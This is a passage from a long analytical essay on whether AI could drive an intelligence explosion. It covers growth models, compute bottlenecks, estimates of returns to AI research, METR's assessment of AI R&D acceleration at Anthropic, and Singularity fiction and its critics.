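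He thinks a sequence of phases is more plausible. Progress starts as an exponential at the speed of human research, then accelerates as AI takes over more of the work and shortens each loop. Once the loops cannot get any shorter, progress settles into a much faster exponential, which levels off at some ceiling. Growth can therefore be faster than any exponential without reaching infinity in finite time. For example, if monthly growth rose from 10 per cent to 20, then 30, and kept rising in this way, A would still be finite on every date.

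Kurzweil, the futurist most closely associated with the Singularity, held a similar view of the mathematics. According to Ord, Kurzweil preferred an equation in which A accelerates forever without reaching infinity, because he could not see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge. He therefore did not expect a singularity in the mathematical sense.

For practical purposes, how far software can improve before reaching a limit matters more than whether its growth would theoretically become infinite. Ten doublings in 40 months would make software about a thousand times more efficient, even if progress then stopped and there was no singularity.

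### When researchers outnumber experiments

Labour is the only input to research in the growth equation, but AI researchers also need computers to test their ideas. If labour and computing are complements, so that each is of little use without the other, large numbers of artificial researchers would end up waiting for computers.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. At zero, neither input can replace the other at all. Above one, enough of either can make up for a shortage of the other. For an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, research output is

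R = 2 ÷ (1/L + 1/K)

where L is labour, K is computing for experiments, and both start at 1. Twice the labour raises output by a third, and ten times the labour raises it by 82 per cent. Unlimited labour at most doubles it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects each automated researcher to do roughly fifty times as much work in a week as a human one. In this example, fifty times the labour multiplies output by 1.96.

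The ceiling is very sensitive to the elasticity. Unlimited labour roughly triples output at an elasticity of 0.61 and multiplies it about thirtyfold at 0.83. There is no ceiling at one or above.

This kind of bottleneck can also turn d from positive to negative. From the balanced start, 1 per cent more labour raises output by about half a per cent. After labour has grown tenfold, another 1 per cent raises it by only about 0.09 per cent. If β is 0.3 and researchers never duplicate one another's work, d begins at 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 and progress accelerates. Once labour is about 2.3 times its starting level, d reaches zero and growth begins to fade. Even a clear period of acceleration is therefore weak evidence that a runaway would last.

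Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity in AI research itself. Tadepalli (2026) reports in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that they got two incompatible answers. When they counted all research computing as the input, the elasticity was 2.58, which means labour can replace computing and there is no ceiling. When they counted experiments at the scale of the leading models, it was −0.10. That is indistinguishable from zero, which means labour can't replace computing at all.

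The difference reflects uncertainty about whether ideas that work in small models also work in large ones. If they do, researchers can test many ideas with little compute, and better software will reduce the compute needed even further. If researchers have to test ideas at full scale, experiments will need more compute every time the leading models grow.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used a tenth of its research computing in 2024 for the final training of models and the rest for experiments. That makes a shortage of computing plausible, but a company may use a lot of computing because it is useful and available, even if it could manage with less.

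### Software, chip design and chip production

Fixed hardware is a reasonable assumption for an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, which would probably be the fastest of Forethought's three types. The growth equation can also describe the other two, which involve chip technology and chip production, if A stands for the technology that is improving. However, the first doubling takes longer when the feedback loop includes factories.

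Ord's examples of how long improvements take range from seconds to decades. AI can redesign its scaffolding, the software that connects a model to its tools and instructions, in seconds. Improving pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, takes months. Replacing the ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on chips takes decades. AI could design better chips for existing factories without waiting for new machines, though somebody would still have to manufacture them.

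The shortest loops are also the most likely to run out of improvements. Ord doubts that an agent would get very far by repeatedly redesigning its own scaffolding while the model inside stayed the same. A slower loop could continue for longer. With d = 0.5 and a first doubling that takes five years, infinitely many doublings would take about 17 years in total. That is far too slow for the runaway Vinge imagined, but it is within Chalmers's timescale of decades.

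In another loop, more capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for the chips and data to make AI still more capable. Cunningham and colleagues think this is plainly happening at individual companies, where revenue has roughly tripled each year. The effect is still hard to find in the whole economy. They cite a survey of over 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

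In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues describe how that could change if abundant AI sped up both the production of goods and inventions outside AI. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) examine the extreme case, in which machines do all production work and can therefore make more machines. Hardware would then no longer be fixed, which would ease the main bottleneck in the software loop.

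Before the current AI boom, the Nobel-winning economist William Nordhaus tested whether the economy as a whole was approaching a runaway. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), he argued that a runaway depended on how easily information could replace conventional inputs, which is the hardware bottleneck on the scale of a whole economy. He looked for signs of a runaway in economic statistics and concluded that it was not near. Those statistics measure growth in general, so a software loop could begin inside a few companies without showing up in them.

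### How fast ideas become harder to find

The best-known evidence on β comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Bloom, Jones and colleagues compared the growth of research effort with the growth of its results in various industries, products and firms, and found research productivity falling sharply everywhere they looked. It now takes more than 18 times as many researchers to double the density of computer chips as it did in the early 1970s. Thorstad used this kind of evidence to argue against sustained growth.

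Economists use the return to research to find the sign of d, because falling productivity alone doesn't determine it. The return is the number of times a technology doubles when the total research put into it doubles. When the technology and the research effort behind it both grow at steady rates, the gain from extra effort cancels the rising difficulty, and the return is the technology's growth rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. This ratio equals λ/β, so a return above one means that d is above zero.

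Chip density has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, or more than twenty times. An eighteenfold increase in researchers is a little over four doublings. The return is therefore about five doublings of density per doubling of researchers, even in the standard example of ideas getting harder to find. This figure probably overstates what the researchers achieved, since chip-makers also spent far more on factories and equipment. But it shows that research productivity can fall steeply while returns stay high enough to sustain a runaway, provided that better technology supplies the extra researchers.

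Some economists question whether the decline is real. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, describes a study by Teresa Fort and colleagues of more than four decades of data on research spending, patents and firm growth. They found that the number of ideas firms got per dollar of research had not fallen and may have risen. Clancy, in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, a review for the OECD, concludes that economists disagree less about the data than the intensity of the debate suggests. The answer depends largely on how research output is measured. A firm can obtain as many patents per dollar as before while each patent improves the technology by a smaller percentage, and the growth equation uses that percentage.

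### Estimates for AI software

Tadepalli compares a new estimate of the return to software research with the results of Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth; Davidson and Thomas Houlden; Ege Erdil and colleagues; and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

| Estimate | What it measures | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Eth | Progress in several fields, divided by growth in research inputs | None given | 1 to 4 |
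| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency of AI on fixed tasks | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the central values are above one, which favours a runaway, but most of the ranges include values both above and below one. Tadepalli gives no central value for Davidson and Eth's range, which starts at the threshold of one.

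Even an exact figure for the return would not determine the speed of a runaway, because the return gives the sign of d but not its size. With a return of two, λ could be 1 and β 0.5, in which case infinitely many doublings would take 41 months in total, including a first doubling of one year. If λ were instead 0.5 and β 0.25, they would take 75 months.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are more doubtful. The economist Noah Smith, summarising their work on his blog Noahpinion, says they found that AI progress has sped up but each unit of it has cost more than the last. They also fitted an economic model and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

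The rising cost is weaker evidence than the model, because it depends on the unit used to measure capability. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests, an AI model gains roughly 6.5 points when it is trained with 2.7 times as much computing. Each further point therefore takes about 17 per cent more computing, however productive the researchers are. If Garicano and Imas used an index like this, they would have found a rising price per point even if research returns were strong enough for a runaway.

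### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

In September 2026, Cunningham and eight other economists asked whether AI was already accelerating its own progress enough to sustain the acceleration. They dropped the assumption that AI does all the research and divided the feedback loop into measurable steps. More efficient software makes models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more effort produces more efficient software.

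In their calculation, software efficiency and research effort each roughly triple every year, which gives a return of one. They assume that better software has the same effect as more computing, so making software 2.7 times as efficient raises a model's score on the Epoch index by 6.5 points. Research effort must then also grow 2.7-fold to make up for ideas becoming harder to find, so each point has to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent. If each point adds more than that, progress accelerates without any growth in computing or human staff.

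The only available figures for the actual gain were rough. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That earlier model dates from February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. Anthropic's engineers later estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, well short of the 15 per cent threshold. Crossing it would have taken a gain of roughly tenfold.

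Cunningham and colleagues think even 9 per cent is too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and faster engineers don't speed up the parts of research that depend on computing. But they think the gain per point is rising. In a note for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, two of them call the calculation "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

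The calculation shows which numbers matter, but its conclusion about the present is easy to overturn. It uses the tripling of software efficiency from a 2024 study, but the paper also cites a 2026 estimate of tenfold growth a year. With that estimate, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, and the loop would already be strong enough. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again, and OpenAI has reported that the share of its research computing used for AI coding grew a hundredfold in six months.

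*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the threshold as a reproduction number, much like the one in Yudkowsky's chain reaction. This number measures the strength of the feedback against the rate at which further progress gets harder. The threshold need not match any particular level of ability, so AI could cross it before anyone noticed an acceleration. Progress can also be very fast below the threshold if people keep adding money and chips.

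Crossing the threshold might produce only a spurt of progress. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of a system than others, especially parts where it can check the result quickly. The parts it could not improve would then become the kind of bottleneck Thorstad describes, and the parts it could improve might already be near their limits. For example, code that already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can improve by at most a factor of two.

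They also allow for an economic form of Chalmers's correlation obstacle, in which progress on optimising algorithms takes off while the economy hardly changes.

### A simulation that explodes in half its runs

Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at the research institute GovAI, published the most explicit estimate in October 2026. Tadepalli objects to treating research effort as a single quantity, because that implies that enough first-year students could replace the best researcher in the field. The model therefore separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing.

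A software explosion needs AI to become both more efficient and more capable. If only efficiency improves, AI needs very little computing power for the tasks it can do, but the tasks that still need people limit research output. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.61 between tasks, unlimited AI labour could multiply research output about sixfold if AI could do half the tasks, and about 370-fold if it could do nine-tenths of them. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of computers has to cover more tasks, and the number of artificial researchers never grows.

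Tadepalli pools four studies and concludes that AI on a fixed set of tasks becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while the staff of the leading companies grows about 2.4-fold. By this estimate, efficiency doubles 1.07 times for each doubling of staff, which is just above the threshold for a runaway.

No one has a list of all the tasks in AI research, so Tadepalli estimates capability from the length of the tasks that AI can complete. METR defines a task's length as the time it takes a skilled person, and since 2023 the length of task at which AI has a 50 per cent success rate has doubled about every 131 days. Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of this growth to software and the rest to more computing. Based on a further estimate of how research work divides between short and long tasks, each doubling of task length automates about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people.

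These figures give a capability return of 3.45, well above the threshold of one. But the estimate of how work divides is fragile because it depends on only 15 test tasks that take people more than four hours. Including tasks that take more than one hour lowers the return to about 1.4, still above the threshold.

Tadepalli then ran the calculation 200,000 times, drawing each input at random from the range that the published evidence supports. Both returns were above one, the model's condition for an explosion, in 49 per cent of the draws. Only the capability return was above one in 37 per cent, only the efficiency return in 7 per cent, and neither in the remaining 7 per cent.

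Tadepalli warns against reading 49 per cent as the probability of an intelligence explosion. It is the share of draws from ranges that the economist chose. The model leaves out experimental computing, so the share is too high if that is a severe bottleneck. The model also counts AI with better judgement than any human researcher only as more efficient labour, which could make the share too low. The more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of the draws. Knowing exactly how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether the model explodes, more than all the other inputs together.

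### Why the answers differ

Some of the disagreement is only apparent, because the studies address different questions. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop sustains itself now, while people still do much of the work. Davidson and Eth ask what would happen if AI did all of it. Tadepalli asks where recent trends would lead if they continued. The loop could be too weak to sustain itself today and still have, on Tadepalli's assumptions, about an even chance of becoming strong enough.

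The studies also disagree widely about how fast software has improved. The four rates that Tadepalli pools range from a gain of about 9 per cent a year to a 3.2-fold gain each year. Used alone, the lowest rate would give an efficiency return of about 0.1, and the highest would give 1.36.

The lowest rate comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but all except a factor of about 2.6 came from changes whose benefit grows with the scale of computing. If good ideas in AI inherently depend on scale in this way, software progress would largely stall once hardware stopped growing, and a runaway on fixed chips would be very unlikely. Cunningham and colleagues suggest instead that researchers may have looked for ideas that suited larger machines because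 their companies expected to have more computing power every year. If hardware stopped growing, they might look for and find different ideas.

Research effort is also hard to measure. Tadepalli counts staff, but a broader measure that includes experimental computing has grown faster, roughly 3.2-fold a year. Dividing the same software progress by that rate gives a return of 0.80, which is too low to sustain an explosion. Counting only staff makes researchers look more productive than they were, but the broader measure includes a resource that a pure software explosion would have to do without.

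More data of the same kind may not be enough, because Ord shows that nobody can tell from returns over a limited period whether a process will run away, since the returns can change later. Experiments could at least measure the bottleneck directly. Cunningham and colleagues propose that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress, using AI labour if human labour costs too much. The cheapest version is a survey asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

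## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

A runaway would have to begin with AI making its own developers more productive, and METR has tested whether AI speeds up programmers. In early 2025 it timed open-source developers on tasks with and without AI tools, and the tasks took 19 per cent longer with the tools. METR (2026) ran a later trial with the tools of late 2025. Developers who returned from the first trial took about 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits about 4 per cent less, though both margins of error include no gain. METR thinks the real gain could be much larger, because the developers and tasks that AI helps most may be missing from the experiment.

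People give higher figures when they estimate their own gains. In a May survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but thought it made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Looking back, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around the time the first trial found that it slowed developers down. The two groups were different, and value is not the same as speed, but the contrast is a reason to discount self-reports. METR (2026) also thought a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report was too small and too coarsely worded to be much use as evidence.

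### Why faster coding need not mean faster progress

Anthropic reported that its output of code had risen eightfold by the second quarter of 2026. Suppose a researcher used to spend half of each week coding. If coding becomes eight times faster and everything else takes as long as before, work that took ten hours would take about 5.6. The researcher would get about 1.8 times as much done, and even instant coding would only double the amount.

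Thomas Kwa, in a note for METR (2026), argued that the real gain was probably larger. If the rest of the job were a strict bottleneck, researchers would have no use for more than twice the code, yet Anthropic produced eight times as much. Extra code must therefore partly replace other work, for example when a researcher tries ten versions of an idea instead of thinking hard about which to try. On a standard economic assumption about how easily code replaces other work, the gain is the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

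The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Kwa says that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. One reader of his note suggested instead that a team can test more product ideas than before but finds good ones about as often.

A gain in researchers' productivity also doesn't speed up AI progress by the same factor. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, works out how much more labour it would take to double the pace of progress. Cotra separates better software from larger training runs, which researchers' extra output does not enlarge. If each had supplied half of past progress, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need computing for experiments, and if that matters as much as their labour, tripling the pace of software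 improvement would take nine times the labour.

Cotra estimates that doubling the pace of progress would require a four- to ninefold gain in labour when the acceleration begins. The required gain then rises because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster, so her rough figure for today is tenfold. She compares this to every researcher living through ten days for each day in the outside world.

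### What METR found at Anthropic

Until November 2026, outsiders had little evidence except public models and what the companies chose to report. Then METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on eleven weeks inside the company, from 12 August to 29 October. METR's staff saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing, and internal surveys, and they interviewed about fifteen people. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

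The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Three of the models were unreleased, and according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training them between July and October.

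METR says it could confidently rule out one explanation, that Anthropic had begun scaling up its training runs faster than before. This had been a reasonable suspicion. In May, Todd had warned in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the impressive Claude Mythos was a single data point, and that its abilities might have come from an unusually large increase in computing power.

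METR guesses that perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration is due to AI. If the pace of research has gone from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase and other causes for 0.2. METR thinks other causes played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, which fits the small and uncertain gains in its trial of that period's tools. AI has helped mainly by assisting people, and METR saw only some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

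80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives part of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent. It argues that a burst of hiring, a new source of data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but would not explain why it lasted. However, a breakthrough might explain this, because a new method can take years to exhaust. Epoch AI found that reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, improved two to three times as fast as other models. So a change of method can speed up progress for some time without AI doing the research.

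METR may have a better argument, but the public can't see it. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and used it to remove most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR admits that readers must therefore rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Its team disagreed about the evidence, and the doubling is the view of most of the people who worked on the project.

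Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of the conclusions and thought it was hard to say exactly how much AI was helping.

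METR lists reasons why its estimate could be wrong in either direction. AECI uses tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on the messier work of ordinary jobs. Anthropic's growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive. On the other hand, some growth rates had risen further very recently, and AECI has sometimes understated how much a model's real-world effects had grown.

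The most dramatic figure, and the least reliable, comes from informal Slack polls in October, in which Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about twelve times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and an individual gain is not a gain for the whole company. Cotra notes that the figure is surprisingly close to her own estimate of ten. But she derived that estimate by assuming that AI had roughly doubled progress, so the match can confirm the doubling only if the polls are better evidence than METR thinks.

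METR is independent in that it relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that the companies give it access to their models. Anthropic invited the assessment shortly before selling shares to the public. Its interests conflict here, because rapid progress may attract investors but an official doubling would bring new obligations.

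### The line Anthropic drew for itself

Those obligations come from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. The policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra describes it, Anthropic meets the threshold when progress is twice the fastest rate it had sustained before AI contributed much, and automated research is a plausible cause. By then the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything in its own AI development.

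Anthropic's estimates of the speed-up stayed just below a factor of two through the summer and early autumn. In August its public risk report described a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, but also said the speed-up could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

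Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the company's tests of the model, reported no sustained doubling of progress due to AI. According to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the card estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, gave an estimate of 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

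The card is therefore weaker evidence against a feedback loop than it first appears. Even if AI has not doubled the pace of progress, it could have raised it by a factor of 1.7 or 1.9, which would be a very large speed-up in any other industry. METR's central guess is also consistent with AI falling short of a doubling. If progress has doubled and AI is responsible for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to 1.8 times the old one.

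METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra, who did not work on the METR assessment or see the redacted material, concludes from the published version that Anthropic has now crossed the threshold. Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold in its filing for the share sale.

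### Why the public trend looks steady

Much less of this is visible in public models. Epoch AI's capabilities index rose faster after the spring of 2024 than before, but has since stayed close to a straight line. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best score was rising by about 15 points a year. Using data up to September 2026, it estimated a rise of about 14 points a year since September 2024. If an acceleration that began at Anthropic in October 2025 had spread to the whole industry and reached released products, it should have started to show by then.

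Both trends could be right. Epoch AI's trend follows the best public model from any company, while METR's follows one company and includes models unavailable to outsiders. A company that was behind can double its pace by catching up, without improving on the field's best model. METR allows for this in its caveat about unusually slow early growth. Alternatively, Epoch AI's trend may lag because it covers only public models, in which case it should steepen as Anthropic releases the newer ones. Thezvi concedes that anyone looking only at public models could have argued that Mythos was a one-off jump in an otherwise unchanged trend, but thinks the internal models refute this.

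The finding surprised people who study the subject full time. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who follows AI automation, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026. METR's own staff had thought a large speed-up was unlikely, because ideas get harder to find and progress depends heavily on computing power.

### How much research AI can lead

Speeding up human researchers is only the first part of the loop. To complete it, AI would have to take over the research itself, and the companies have begun to publish measures of this. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February, though people still supervise that work. Anthropic defined the categories, and its own models made the ratings, as it acknowledged. Outsiders can't rate the work themselves,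 so the increase is more informative than the 26 per cent figure.

OpenAI made a similar claim in September in *Research acceleration*, announcing that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern". It meant a system that can complete well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. People had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours, according to OpenAI figures reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, from the news site Help Net Security.

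The technologist and writer Ramez Naam used OpenAI's data to argue that an intelligence explosion is not imminent. In a guest post summarised by Noahpinion, he wrote that AI can still automate only short pieces of the research process. He expects each gain in capability to bring a smaller gain in research speed, and further acceleration to require exponentially more computing and money. He estimated that this feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to cause an intelligence explosion. In a follow-up, he argued that swarms of AI agents are less effective than many people believe.

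Naam also wrote that there was no sign yet of faster progress. METR's report has since weakened that claim, though it weakens the rest of his case less, because progress can speed up even if each improvement contributes too little to the next one to keep the process going. But METR's account also suggests that Naam's first argument matters less than it seems to, because Anthropic apparently gained most of its speed by using AI as an assistant, without handing over whole projects.

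The most direct independent test of AI on whole research projects is *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), in which Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both papers the agents produced. Two papers are a small sample, and authors might favour their own approach to a question. Still, the result fits the view that AI is better at carrying out research than at judging what makes it good.

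Dwarkesh Patel expects that gap to close as suddenly as it did in mathematics. By his account, AI could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, but has since solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. He argues that AI overtakes people in any field where it can check its answers and practise thousands of times, and that AI research is such a field. He also thinks that much of this research consists of persisting with problems and connecting ideas from neighbouring fields, and that current models already do both very well.

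Patel's comparison works well for tasks such as making code run faster. It is weaker for ideas that researchers have to test in a large model, because a training run can take months, while checking a formal proof takes little computing. Neither field has an automatic way to check whether a question is worth pursuing. The mathematical results show that AI can be extremely good at solving problems that people have already stated, but Kirgis's agents struggled with a less clearly defined job.

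### The claim of sixty years without evidence

Shortly before most of this evidence appeared, Mohamed El Louadi of the University of Tunis argued in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) that there was none. El Louadi wrote that nobody had observed an intelligence explosion in the sixty years since Good described it, and added that experiments in self-improvement had produced modest gains for a cycle or two and then levelled off. The paper also said that humans had conceived every major advance in AI design, that progress had followed smooth curves, and that each gain had required more resources than the last.

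The past sixty years are a weak test of whether AI can speed up its own development, because for nearly all of that time no machine could do useful AI research and there was no feedback loop to observe. METR's first trial found that AI was still slowing programmers down in early 2025.

Later evidence has most weakened El Louadi's claim that progress shows no bend. He supported it with a graph whose line he calculated from the growth of computing, using an established relation between computing and performance, so the line would have been straight however fast software improved. He also showed that annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending rose almost fivefold. But MMLU scores cannot exceed 100 per cent, so gains have to shrink as models approach the top. If METR's guess about AI's share is roughly right, its finding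 also counts against his view that progress depends entirely on resources people add.

His central claim still holds. There is no public evidence of a system repeatedly improving itself in an open-ended way without people. Nearly all the work in Chen and colleagues' survey concerned systems that improve against a fixed outside test while people audit the results. McCandlish likewise reads METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

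### What measurement would separate the two sides

Both sides could accept that AI helped Anthropic move faster in 2026 and still disagree about what comes next. Suppose research effort had to triple every year to sustain the old pace of software improvement. Under the growth equation, it would have to grow ninefold every year to sustain twice that pace. If people and computing still supplied a threefold increase, the boost from AI would have to triple every year to maintain the doubled pace. If AI stopped getting more helpful, progress would gradually slow again.

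The pace of the next few generations of models is therefore more informative than the doubling. If the pace rises further without faster growth in computing, that would be evidence for a runaway, while a return towards the old rate would suggest a temporary boost. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next twelve months, but it is not confident in this view, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

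A company could measure AI's share more directly by adapting the experiment that Cunningham and colleagues proposed. It could give randomly chosen teams its newest internal model and other teams an older one, with the same amount of computing for each team. After some months, it would compare how much each team had improved the models, rather than how much code each had written. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is concerned the acceleration might be limited to tasks a computer can mark, so experts would also need to grade some open-ended work.

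Only the companies can run such experiments, and outsiders would need access like METR's to check them. McCandlish has promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis of its speed. Chen and colleagues say the field's most neglected area is measuring self-improvement well enough to guide governance.

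## Why critics call it science fiction, metaphor or religion

Many people who dismiss the Singularity have never looked at measurements of AI research. They object to the idea itself, saying that it came from a novelist, is only a figure of speech, or is a religion in technical language. Some add that no evidence could refute it. All four objections stem partly from Vinge's fiction, where he developed the idea alongside his essays and talks.

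### Vinge's novels

In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), a few people wake from suspended animation some fifty million years in the future and find that the rest of humanity has vanished. The characters suggest ecological collapse, nuclear war and aliens as possible causes. Stephens (2015), in *The Technological Singularity*, a thesis on the ideologies behind the idea, quotes the explanation Vinge favours. One character says that progress had been exponential for centuries, that by 2200 people could increase human intelligence itself, and that they could soon achieve any goal that anyone could state without contradiction. The character calls what followed a Singularity rather than an extinction, and says the new models needed to describe it are "beyond our intelligence".

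Vinge never shows the Singularity. In a 1999 essay on the metaphor, Brand explains that the characters reconstruct it from a record that stops after innovations that used to take years were taking months and then days.

In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), Vinge changes the laws of physics so that he can write about a galaxy that superintelligence has not taken over. He divides the galaxy into zones, with Earth in the Slow Zone, where people can think but cannot travel faster than light or build superhuman machines. Faster-than-light travel works further out, in the Beyond, and superhuman minds called Powers arise only in the outermost zone, the Transcend. A hostile Power drives the plot, but the zones limit the role of most other Powers, so the story can also follow traders, children and the inhabitants of a medieval planet.

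*A Deepness in the Sky* (1999) takes place in the Slow Zone thousands of years earlier. Its characters call the things they cannot have "Failed Dreams", and Walton (2011) points out in *A Finite Future* that their societies have lived with such disappointments for millennia. In his 2007 talk, Vinge used nearly the same phrase for the period in which the real Singularity fails to arrive.

He believed other writers faced the same difficulty. In his 1993 essay, he suggested that science fiction writers may have been the first to feel the Singularity's effects. Those who tried to predict in detail what technology would do met "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place the unknowable millions of years away, but now their most careful extrapolations showed it arriving soon. Even empires confined to the solar system seemed to belong to posthuman beings.

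The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction lists several ways to write around the Singularity. Authors can write about animals or people whom it leaves behind, stop the story just before it happens, or skip over it, as Vinge did. In *Accelerando* (2005), the British novelist Charles Stross uses characters who witness it. They can upload their minds and return from death, but they stay human enough for readers to follow as machines turn the solar system into a Matrioshka brain, a set of computers nested around the Sun to use its energy.

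Stross complained that other writers had turned the idea into "a substitute for magic pixie dust that could do anything" (quoted in Canavan 2008). The novelist Cory Doctorow, who has written fiction with Stross, was more generous to Singularity novels in Boing Boing's *The Singularity won't be heaven* (2010). He was responding to the journalist Annalee Newitz, who had accused believers of basing their visions on old fantasies and ignoring the new problems that technology creates. Doctorow allows that this may be true of people who treat the Singularity as a scientific prediction or a social project, but he thinks it is less true of the novels, which are often about hidden problems in the solutions.

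### A story mistaken for a forecast

The novelist Jo Walton read *Marooned in Realtime* in 1987 and thought it contained a terrific science fiction idea. In a 2008 essay for Reactor, she recalls her astonishment when Vinge claimed in the afterword to believe the idea, which had seemed to her "too obviously silly for anyone to really believe".

Walton compares Vinge to someone in 1950 who notices that top travel speed has risen from twenty miles an hour to supersonic within a century and therefore expects faster-than-light travel by 1983. Jets in 2008 were only slightly faster than in 1950. She argues that inventions improve for a while and then plateau, and that people then come up with something different, such as the internet.

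This is a good argument against extending one curve forever, but a weaker one against Broderick (2012), who describes progress as a series of S-shaped curves, each replacing the last as it flattens. Walton also claims that computers in 2008 were only incrementally better than in 1987. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, it rose more than a thousandfold over that period. Her claim is fairer as a description of what using a computer felt like, and that is a difficulty for Vinge, who based his date for the Singularity on hardware.

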